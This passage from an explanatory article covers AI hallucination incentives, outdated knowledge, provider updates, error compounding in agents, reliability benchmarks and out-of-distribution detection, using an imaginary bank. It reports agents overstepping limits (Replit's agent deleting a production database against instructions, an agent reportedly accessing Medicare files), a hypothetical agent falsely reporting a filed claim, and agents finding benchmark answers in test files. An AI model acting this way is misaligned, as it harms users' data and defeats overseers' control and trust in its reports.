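where $r$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that appear only once, and $m$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With $r=20\%$, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 19%. With a million examples, the correction terms are much larger and the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%. A more general theorem links this to classification: a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones.

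The theorems don't imply that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it also doesn't imitate ordinary text. Some errors present from the start also have causes other than a lack of knowledge. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials, partly because the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

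### Why later training doesn't stop the guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain by replying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess that is right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average, and an abstention scores zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

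A model might reliably answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. If it guesses on those 40, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average. If it abstains, it gets 60 right and none wrong, but ranks lower when only correct answers earn credit. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

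They propose to deduct $L$ points for each wrong answer and to state this rule in the question. A guess then scores $p-L(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With $L=3$, guessing pays only above 75%. The model that guesses on everything would now score $64-3\times36=-44$, against 60 for the one that abstains.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores and are accurate to within a point or two.

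| | Right / wrong / no answer | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for the fourth, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues caution that they used default settings and didn't set out to compare the models with one another.

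Stating the rule may work less well on small models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. But raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models responded to the option to abstain but barely responded to the threshold, even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct.

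Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated estimate of the probability that each answer was right. This worked well at 50% when Moon calibrated the estimate on the test questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another, it did worse at 75% than just offering "I abstain". A bank that calibrates such a filter on last year's questions runs the same risk.

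Published hallucination rates need careful reading because "hallucination rate" has several definitions. The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis correctly, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to roughly 38% of all questions, not 90%. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses the same term for the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining.

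### An interest rate that has moved

Suppose the assistant's training text ends in June, when the central bank's rate is 4%. Thousands of web pages give that figure, so the model completes "The central bank's rate is" with "4%" in 95% of its replies. In September the central bank cuts the rate to 3.5%. When customers ask the same question, the model still computes the same probabilities, so the share of correct replies falls from 95% to at most 5%.

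This is a pure concept shift, so monitoring only the questions and replies cannot detect it. The consistency check also fails, since two samples will usually agree on 4%. The theory of rare facts gives no warning either, because this fact was common. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier version of that theory defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. By that definition, "4%" remains a fact after the cut.

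The training cutoff is the date on which the training text ends. Knowledge of the months just before it may also be weak, because people had little time to write about them before the cutoff. A reply that gives the rate "as of June" would still be true in September, but it helps only if the customer notices the date.

SimpleQA scores don't measure this kind of error, because the test includes only questions whose answers don't change over time. The training cutoff matters much less for some tasks than for others. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 50 easy programming problems whose first public solutions dated from December 2022. Most of GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, according to OpenAI, but its March 2023 version solved 52% of the problems. A model can sometimes solve a new programming problem with skills it learned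 in training, but it can't use those skills to work out what a rate decision made after training was.

### Customers who ask about something else

An assistant's overall accuracy can also fall because its users start asking different questions. Suppose a bank's assistant correctly answers 95% of questions about cards and 70% of questions about mortgages. If 90% of questions are about cards and the rest are about mortgages, 92.5% of its replies are right. Then the bank launches a new mortgage, and half of the questions are about mortgages. The assistant is as accurate as before on each topic, but only 82.5% of its replies are right, and wrong replies rise from 75 to 175 per thousand.

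Unlike the change in the interest rate, this change can be seen in the questions. The bank could estimate the damage by having staff grade a sample of answers on each topic and weighting the results by the new mix, but only for topics the sample covers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) list prompts that differ from the training text as a separate cause of error. Their example is a question asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong because its wording is unusual.

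### A new model behind an old name

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. Their study is the best-known evidence on provider updates, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% |
| Code that runs and passes its tests as written | 52% | 10% |
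| The same code after removing added text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical exam questions | 87% | 82% |
| Opinion questions answered | 98% | 22% |

Formatting caused the fall in working code. The June version put quotation marks around its code, which a chat window displays neatly but a programming environment can't run. With the marks removed, more of the code worked than in March. The relevant figure is 70% for a programmer who copies the code by hand and 10% for an automated pipeline.

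The result on prime numbers was disputed. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), the first version of the study tested the models only on primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model "composite", and they found no decline when they tested composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, only of changed behaviour in response to certain prompts.

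Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which gave the figures in the table. On this balanced set, the June model called almost every number composite, but the March model got most numbers of both kinds right, so the objection holds only for the June model. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the March model wrote 638 characters on average, while the June model wrote four. Without that instruction, accuracy was 60% in March and 51% in June, so most of the drop came from the missing steps. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour, but a business that relied on the old prompt would still have received the wrong answers.

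Customers could select either of these two dated versions by name. A later test came closer to a silent change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider can reassign to a new version. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. For *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom (2026) interviewed data and technology executives at 41 organisations and found that suppliers sometimes change models without adequate notice. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, had already complained that nobody could build dependable software on a platform with undocumented changes.

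Provider updates are the easiest of the four sources to detect, because the bank can send the same questions every week and compare the replies without knowing the right answers. Some replies will differ by chance. When Chen and colleagues asked the same version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7% for the June one. Between the two versions, 27% differed, which is well above what chance would explain. The comparison shows that the model has changed, but not whether it has become better or worse.

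### Retrieval as a partial remedy

The usual remedy for outdated knowledge is retrieval, the kind of search that the assistant already runs on the bank's product documents. If the search adds the central bank's September notice to the prompt, "3.5%" becomes the expected continuation, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. The bank can update the document collection in minutes, while retraining a large model can take months.

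The answer is then only as current as the collection. Many search systems rank passages by how closely they match the question, and an expired price list matches a question about fees as well as the new one does. Suppose the search finds the current notice for 90% of questions about the rate, an old notice for 8% and nothing for 2%. If the model follows the notice it is given, 90% of the replies are right, where almost none were before. But the 8% of replies based on an old notice now link to an official document, which makes them harder to doubt. For the other 2%, the model relies on its training data again and may guess.

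The interviews by van der Meulen and colleagues confirm that poor collections are a practical problem. One executive's team assumed that all its data were good and in one place, then spent an inordinate amount of time fixing them. Retrieval can also find documents that a user had permission to read but would never have come across, such as records of executives' salaries. These are reports from users, so they show that the problems occur but not how often.

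The connection between the search and the model can fail too. Chen and colleagues tested a system that searched Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. It gave the expected answer to 1.2% of them with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June version. In one March example, the model found the right answer but left out a label that the surrounding software required, so the software returned an error message. The message made that failure visible, but if the software had accepted any reply without checking its format or source, a wrong answer would have reached the user in the same way as a right one.

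## Agentic systems: errors that build up over many actions

A wrong answer from the imaginary bank's customer-service assistant does harm only if the customer acts on it. If the bank's dispute agent misreads a date, the agent itself acts on the mistake, perhaps by crediting an account and filing a claim. Each later action may be consistent with the misread date, which makes the original error harder to find.

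### The loop, one step at a time

Suppose a customer says that she didn't make a \$300 hotel payment. The agent handles her case by repeating five steps:

1. Read the state. The software puts the customer's message, the case file, the bank's instructions and any notes from earlier runs (the agent's memory) into one long prompt.
2. Plan. The language model writes what to do next, such as looking up the transaction.
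3. Call a tool. The surrounding software recognises part of that text as a command and executes it.
4. Read the result. The software adds the tool's response to the prompt.
5. Continue or stop. The model either plans another action or writes a closing message.

Each step can go wrong without causing an error message:

| Step | Example of an error | Why nothing looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the state | A note in memory gives a refund limit that the bank has since lowered | The note was true when the agent wrote it |
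| Plan | The agent skips the check for an earlier credit on the same payment | All the steps it does take succeed |
| Call a tool | It uses the tool for goodwill refunds instead of the one for provisional credits | The customer gets the right amount |
| Read the result | The card network now writes dates with the month first | "03/04/2026" is a valid date either way |
| Continue or stop | The model reports that it has filed a claim when it hasn't | The report is fluent text, like any hallucination, and the case closes |

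Pan and colleagues classify choosing the wrong tool, trusting stale memory and skipping validation as failures of an agent's "operational loop". They also include retrying without limit and asking a person for help too late.

### When an interface or a policy changes

Most of what an agent reads comes from other software, so a lasting change in that software is a regime shift for the agent, even if nothing has changed for the bank's customers. Suppose the hotel payment took place on 4 March, the agent handles the complaint on 10 May, and the card network accepts claims for 60 days. The payment is 67 days old, too old for a claim. But the network has just switched to month-first dates, and the agent still reads "03/04/2026" as 3 April. It counts 37 days, credits the customer and files a claim that the network rejects weeks later.

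The agent would misread 132 of the year's 365 dates in this way. Another 12, such as 5 May, look the same in both formats. The remaining 221 would give an impossible month, such as 25, which might cause an error message. The bank could also notice the new format by checking a few hundred dates together, since numbers above 12 would start to appear in the second position.

A change of policy can be harder to see. Suppose the bank lowers the largest credit the agent may grant without approval from \$500 to \$200. The next day's disputes look like those of the day before, but the right action for a \$300 dispute is now to ask a clerk. This is a pure concept shift, so the bank can't detect it by monitoring the disputes. Unlike a recession, though, the change has a known date, so the bank can retest the agent before the new limit takes effect, provided whoever sets the limit knows the agent depends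 on it. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid.

### How an agent changes its own inputs

An agent also changes the data it will read next. If $s_t$ is the state that the agent reads at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it takes, then the next state comes from a distribution that depends on both:

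$$s_{t+1}\sim P(\,\cdot\mid s_t,\,a_t)$$

Suppose the agent asks the hotel for evidence but sends the email to the wrong address, so the hotel never replies. After ten days, the agent takes the silence to mean that the hotel has no evidence, and it closes the case in the customer's favour. The case file correctly records an email, ten days without a reply and a decision that follows the bank's rules. A clerk who reads the file would have to check the address to find the mistake.

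An early error can also lead to situations that never arise in correct runs, such as an account with two credits for one payment. If the bank's tests contain only correct case files, this situation is out-of-distribution for the agent, although nothing outside the bank has changed. Restarting the agent doesn't necessarily help, because the second credit stays in the account and a false note in memory can affect next week's cases.

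### The arithmetic of long tasks

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance of a flawless run of 50 steps is

$$0.99^{50}\approx 61\%$$

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 61% chance of completing a 50-step run without an error. At 98% per step, the chance is only 36%. A changed interface that causes one extra error in every hundred steps could therefore turn an agent that usually succeeds into one that usually fails. To complete 99% of its 50-step runs without an error, the agent would need to get 99.98% of its steps right.

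Real errors aren't independent. Suppose 5% of runs involve a tool whose interface has changed, and the agent gets 82% of steps right in those runs and 99.9% in all the others. The average is still 99% per step, but now about 90% of runs are flawless, because the errors are concentrated in a few runs. The formula that doesn't need independence is

$$\Pr(\text{no error in } n \text{ steps})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(\text{step } i \text{ right}\mid \text{all earlier steps right})$$

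This formula depends only on how the agent performs when it has made no mistakes so far. If early mistakes make later ones more likely, the failed runs get worse, but the number of flawless runs doesn't fall.

Agents also repair some of their errors. If the agent notices and corrects four out of five, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and again about 90% of runs succeed. This works best for errors that produce a visible sign, such as a rejected command. An agent that rechecks the 60-day limit using the misread date will get 37 days again. A second agent may not help much either, because Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together. Multiplying their individual failure rates therefore underestimates how often they all fail. A bank that counts only completed cases may also miss a rise in authorisation violations.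 In other experiments Pan and colleagues cite, some chains of agents that delegated work to one another committed more of these violations as the chains grew longer, even when they completed more tasks.

A similar calculation applies to repeated tasks. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time completes eight separate, randomly picked cases in a row $0.8^8\approx17\%$ of the time. If it attempts the same case eight times, the chance that it succeeds every time is at least 17% and can be much higher. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 70% of cases, never succeeds on 10%, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20%. Its average is still 80%, but it would get about 70% of cases right eight times running.

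Real agents show a similar mixture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from the research organisation METR, describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A bank can find the cases that always fail by testing and send them to a clerk, but a case that fails one time in five may well pass the test.

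### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Most tests of agents report only the average success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measured four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
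| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, after changes to the format of data and tools, and after rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined measure, the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

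The overall score is the average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because including it in the average could hide a rare disaster.

They tested 15 models, or versions of models, released between March 2024 and May 2026:

- OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.5;
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash;
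- Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

The first benchmark, GAIA, consists of questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Rabanser and colleagues used the 165 questions in its validation set. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that supported it, to limit random variation.

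For a task with a success rate of $\hat p$ over the five runs, outcome consistency is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four have the same result, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the team's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction. The new formula gives slightly high scores with only five runs, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average.

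An agent can score high on consistency and still perform badly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that old model an accuracy of only 20.5% but an outcome consistency of 0.76, because it fails most tasks on every attempt. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 was about three times as accurate, at 60.3%, but its consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.80. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an outcome consistency of 0.83. Given the possible consistency scores for a single task, it must have succeeded on some of its five attempts and failed on others for between 18% and 27% of the questions.

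### What the fault and environment tests covered

In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault. Nine out of ten faults were timeouts, server errors, refusals because of too many requests, or lost connections, all of which are easy to recognise. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. None was a complete and plausible response with the wrong content, like the misread date. The published pseudocode also shows the test software retrying each faulty call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%, before passing the fault to the agent. The agent would then have met a fault in only

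$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=2.1\%$$

of its calls. The 15 agents kept between 81% and 100% of their normal accuracy, and most kept at least 97%. This is reassuring about brief outages but provides little evidence about silent errors.

In the environment test, Rabanser and colleagues changed the format of the data but not its meaning. For example, they changed "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and 14:00 to 2:00 PM. The agents kept between 82% and 100% of their accuracy. The test didn't include a new refund rule or a field that keeps its name but changes its meaning, and they acknowledge that they covered only some of the changes agents face in practice.

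Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more on average, and the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently can run a completely different web search, and its later steps then build on that misunderstanding.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steeply. The figures below come from Princeton's *Provider* page on Google and *Agent* page on GPT-5.5. Each cell gives accuracy, then overall reliability.

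| Model and release date | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% / 0.78 | 71.8% / 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% / 0.82 | 82.1% / 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7% / 0.74 | 59.0% / 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% / 0.84 | 80.8% / 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 62.8% / 0.79 | 79.5% / 0.89 |

Gains in accuracy and reliability aren't directly comparable, since reliability scores start high and have less room to rise. A fairer comparison is how much each new model reduced the shortfall from a perfect score. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, the error rate on GAIA halved, from 47.5% to 23.8%, while the shortfall in reliability fell by only about a fifth, from 0.22 to 0.18. The conclusion therefore holds for this pair by either measure. The cheaper Flash models improved more, particularly on τ-bench, so "slightly" doesn't describe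 every case.

Some of the improvement in reliability may also be a side effect of accuracy. Predictability enters the overall score as the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task scores 0.59 if it is right half the time and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time, even though it is no better at telling which tasks it will fail. This seems to have happened with the Flash models on τ-bench. Their predictability rose from 0.60 to 0.82, but their discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, went from 0.53 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A bank couldn't have used either model's confidence to choose which cases a clerk should review. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even modest discrimination on that benchmark.

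Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes them harder to audit.

Newer models broke the rules of τ-bench less often. The most common violation among all models was a wrong charge or refund. Another language model judged the violations, so the counts may contain errors. It examined the whole run because an agent can reach the right result after skipping an identity check. GAIA had a related problem: agents could find the correct answers in a file on the test system or in copies on the web. The researchers had to block both routes before publishing their final results.

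The final results include models released up to May 2026. According to Princeton's tracker, the team hadn't yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so it is unclear whether the pattern continues in later models. Toloka, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, separately tested 18 models on what it considers routine office tasks. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, Toloka's report on the test, ranks GPT-5.5 first, but the model succeeded in all five attempts on only 52% of tasks. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that agents need more testing.

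### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR measures how an agent's success rate depends on the length of a task, defined as the estimated time a human expert takes to complete it. It runs the agent on a set of tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so neither horizon is the time an agent spends working.

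In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, was three hours and six minutes, according to Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon*. Given eight unrelated tasks of about that length, the model would fail at least one of them 83% of the time.

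If errors arrived at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of

$$16\times\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 5.2\ \text{hours}$$

The lower measured figure suggests that the model fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. Both corrections could be much larger or close to zero. Applying the 30% and 20% corrections here would give a 50% horizon of 11.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.7 hours, almost exactly what a constant error rate would produce.

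METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, probably because too few of them are long. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or more. A 99% horizon would be more useful to a bank, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The tasks mostly involve software, and they are self-contained and clearly specified. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can handle three hours of a dispute clerk's work with 80% success.

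### Replit and Medicare

Replit sells software that writes and runs programs from instructions in ordinary language. In 2025, its AI agent deleted a production database, which holds the live data a service relies on, although its instructions prohibited this. Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing could have revealed the weakness beforehand, for instance by rewording the prohibition and checking whether the agent still obeyed it. This is plausible, but they argued it after the event and didn't run the test on Replit's agent.

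In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. Such a delay matters more for an agent than for a system that only gives advice, because an agent can repeat an unauthorised action many times before anyone reviews it.

Neither incident has been shown to be a case of regime shift. An investigator would have to show that the agent behaved acceptably under earlier conditions, that a tool, a policy or the surrounding data then changed, and that this change caused the failure. An agent can also delete a database or open the wrong files under the same conditions its developer tested, if the error is rare enough or the tests don't look for it. The two incidents also don't show how often agents fail in this way. As Pan and colleagues point out, calculating a failure rate also requires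 a measure of use, such as the number of tasks or tool calls, and incident reports rarely include one.

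## Checking whether a single input is unlike the training data

Many of the failures described so far would do less harm if the software detected unfamiliar inputs and passed them to a person before anyone acted on the output. Several kinds of check are designed to detect such inputs one at a time. They are good at detecting inputs that look nothing like the training data, but much worse at detecting inputs of a new kind that resemble a known class.

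### A score and a threshold

When a widow asked the imaginary bank to close her husband's account, its message classifier labelled her message a "dispute" with 94% confidence. The bank could add a check that works like this:

1. Choose a score $s(x)$ that tends to be high for familiar messages.
2. Before launch, compute it for several thousand messages of the known kinds, and set a threshold $\tau$ that 95% of them reach.
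3. In use, accept the classifier's label if $s(x)\ge\tau$.
4. Otherwise, refer the message to a clerk.

*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a common choice is to set the threshold so that it keeps 95% of the familiar inputs. The bank needs only familiar messages to do this, which is convenient because it has no examples of the kinds it hasn't thought of. But without those examples, it can't tell in advance how many unfamiliar messages will get through.

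If 1% of 10,000 messages are unfamiliar and the check catches 70% of those, the clerk receives 70 unfamiliar messages and 495 familiar ones. Only about one in eight of the messages the clerk receives is unfamiliar.

Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the loan example. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A more practical measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs the check accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, reports separate averages for "near" datasets, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which don't.

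### Five common scores

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $\max_k p_k$ | How far one known class leads the others |
| Negative energy | $\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$ | How large the logits are overall |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | $\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$ | How far the features lie from those of the nearest known class |
| Disagreement | $H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)$ | How much $M$ models differ about the label |
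| Likelihood | $p(x)$ | How densely the training data lie around the input |

For distance and disagreement, a high value indicates an unfamiliar input, so the software reverses the sign before applying the threshold.

MSP is the classifier's ordinary confidence, and it depends only on the gaps between the logits. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (−6, −9, −10) both give 94%, but their negative energies are 4.07 and −5.93. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. MSP divides by that denominator, which removes the logits' overall level. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which a network assigned a top probability of 100% to a familiar image and 99% to an unfamiliar picture of a house number. The negative energies, 11.19 and 7.11, were much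 easier to tell apart. Energy doesn't prevent overconfidence on extreme inputs, because if the top logit keeps growing as an input becomes more extreme, the negative energy grows too.

Mahalanobis distance uses the features $h$ from the layer before the logits. The average of those features for class $c$ is $\mu_c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary around the class averages. If the features vary independently, the formula squares the gap between each feature and its class average, divides it by that feature's variance, and adds up the results. A gap of 10 adds 25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but only 1 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10.

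Disagreement is the entropy of the networks' average prediction, $\bar p$, minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.69 when two classes split it evenly. Suppose two networks both give "dispute" and "fraud" 50% each. The entropy of $\bar p$ is 0.69, and so is the entropy of each prediction, so the disagreement is 0. If one network instead gives "dispute" 100% and the other gives "fraud" 100%, $\bar p$ is the same, but each prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 0.69.

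Likelihood requires a separate generative model, trained on the inputs without their labels.

### Why a dog can pass for a cat

Li and colleagues argue that checks of this kind measure the wrong thing. Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about which known class is right, and scores based on features measure how far the input is from the training data, using whatever features the network happened to learn. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

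Their network for classifying aeroplanes, cats and trucks, mentioned earlier, labelled 95% of familiar images correctly. But the Mahalanobis score was barely better than chance at separating dogs from familiar images (AUROC 0.537), because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks.

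A familiar input can also be mistaken for an unfamiliar one. Many familiar photographs contain several objects, so more than one label could be right and the network's confidence is low. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. At the bank, a message that mentions both a fee and a fraud would go to a clerk even though the classifier has seen hundreds like it.

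Li and colleagues also tried to find out where the Mahalanobis score loses accuracy. They used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared three AUROCs:

- $A_{\text{Maha}}$, for the ordinary score;
- $A_{\text{selected}}$, for the same score using only the 32 to 256 combinations of features that worked best on the new images;
- $A_{\text{oracle}}$, for a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and new images.

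Only the ordinary score is available in practice, since the others require examples of the new images. The total shortfall then splits into three parts:

$$1-A_{\text{Maha}}=\underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

The dog problem is one of indistinguishable features, meaning the network never learned what sets the new images apart. When the problem is irrelevant features, the network may have learned a few useful ones, but ordinary variation in hundreds of others hides the difference. Selecting the useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four networks. But the selection that worked best for one collection of new images made detection worse on two others, so nobody can choose the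 right features before knowing what the new inputs will be.

Li and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the first part irreducible for any method that uses the features. Their oracle was linear, and a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, independently found a similar gap in tests across 19 settings with documents, text and images. A linear classifier with access to the new examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, while detectors without that access did worse. The gap was wide for posts about Mac hardware, where the detectors scored 0.51 to 0.60 against the classifier's 0.88, and much narrower for office memos, where they scored 0.91 to 0.94 against 0.985.

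One detector originally had an AUROC of only 0.326 on the memos, far below chance. The test had labelled memos as unfamiliar, although the model had trained on them. When Balachandran retrained the model without them, the same detector scored 0.911. A very low AUROC can therefore result from a fault in the test.

### Larger models, ensembles and other remedies

Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, so fewer new images are indistinguishable from familiar ones, but progress is slow. On a difficult set of new classes, the threshold that kept 95% of familiar images also let through 77% of the new ones with ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and 56% with the largest model that Li and colleagues tested. Even the oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC with that largest model, because the model's features didn't distinguish some new images from familiar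 ones. Some models did much better, but their earlier training had included the supposedly new images.

Ensembles only measure doubt about which known label is right. As a classifier trains on more pictures of cats and dogs, its uncertainty about the right parameters shrinks towards zero, even though it could still be shown an aeroplane. Li and colleagues ran a test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training data grew. They used a mathematical approximation of the uncertainty in one model's last layer, not an actual ensemble. Networks that start from different random parameters might keep some useful disagreement for longer.

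Adding an "other" class helped when the new inputs resembled the examples in it. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice. Training a network to give low confidence on a broad collection of unusual images improved detection in most tests, but it also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. That would be a serious drawback for a hospital whose new scanner produces images that look different from the old ones.

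A generative model seems more promising, since it estimates how likely an input is under the training distribution. But the check needs to compare that with how likely the input is under some other distribution:

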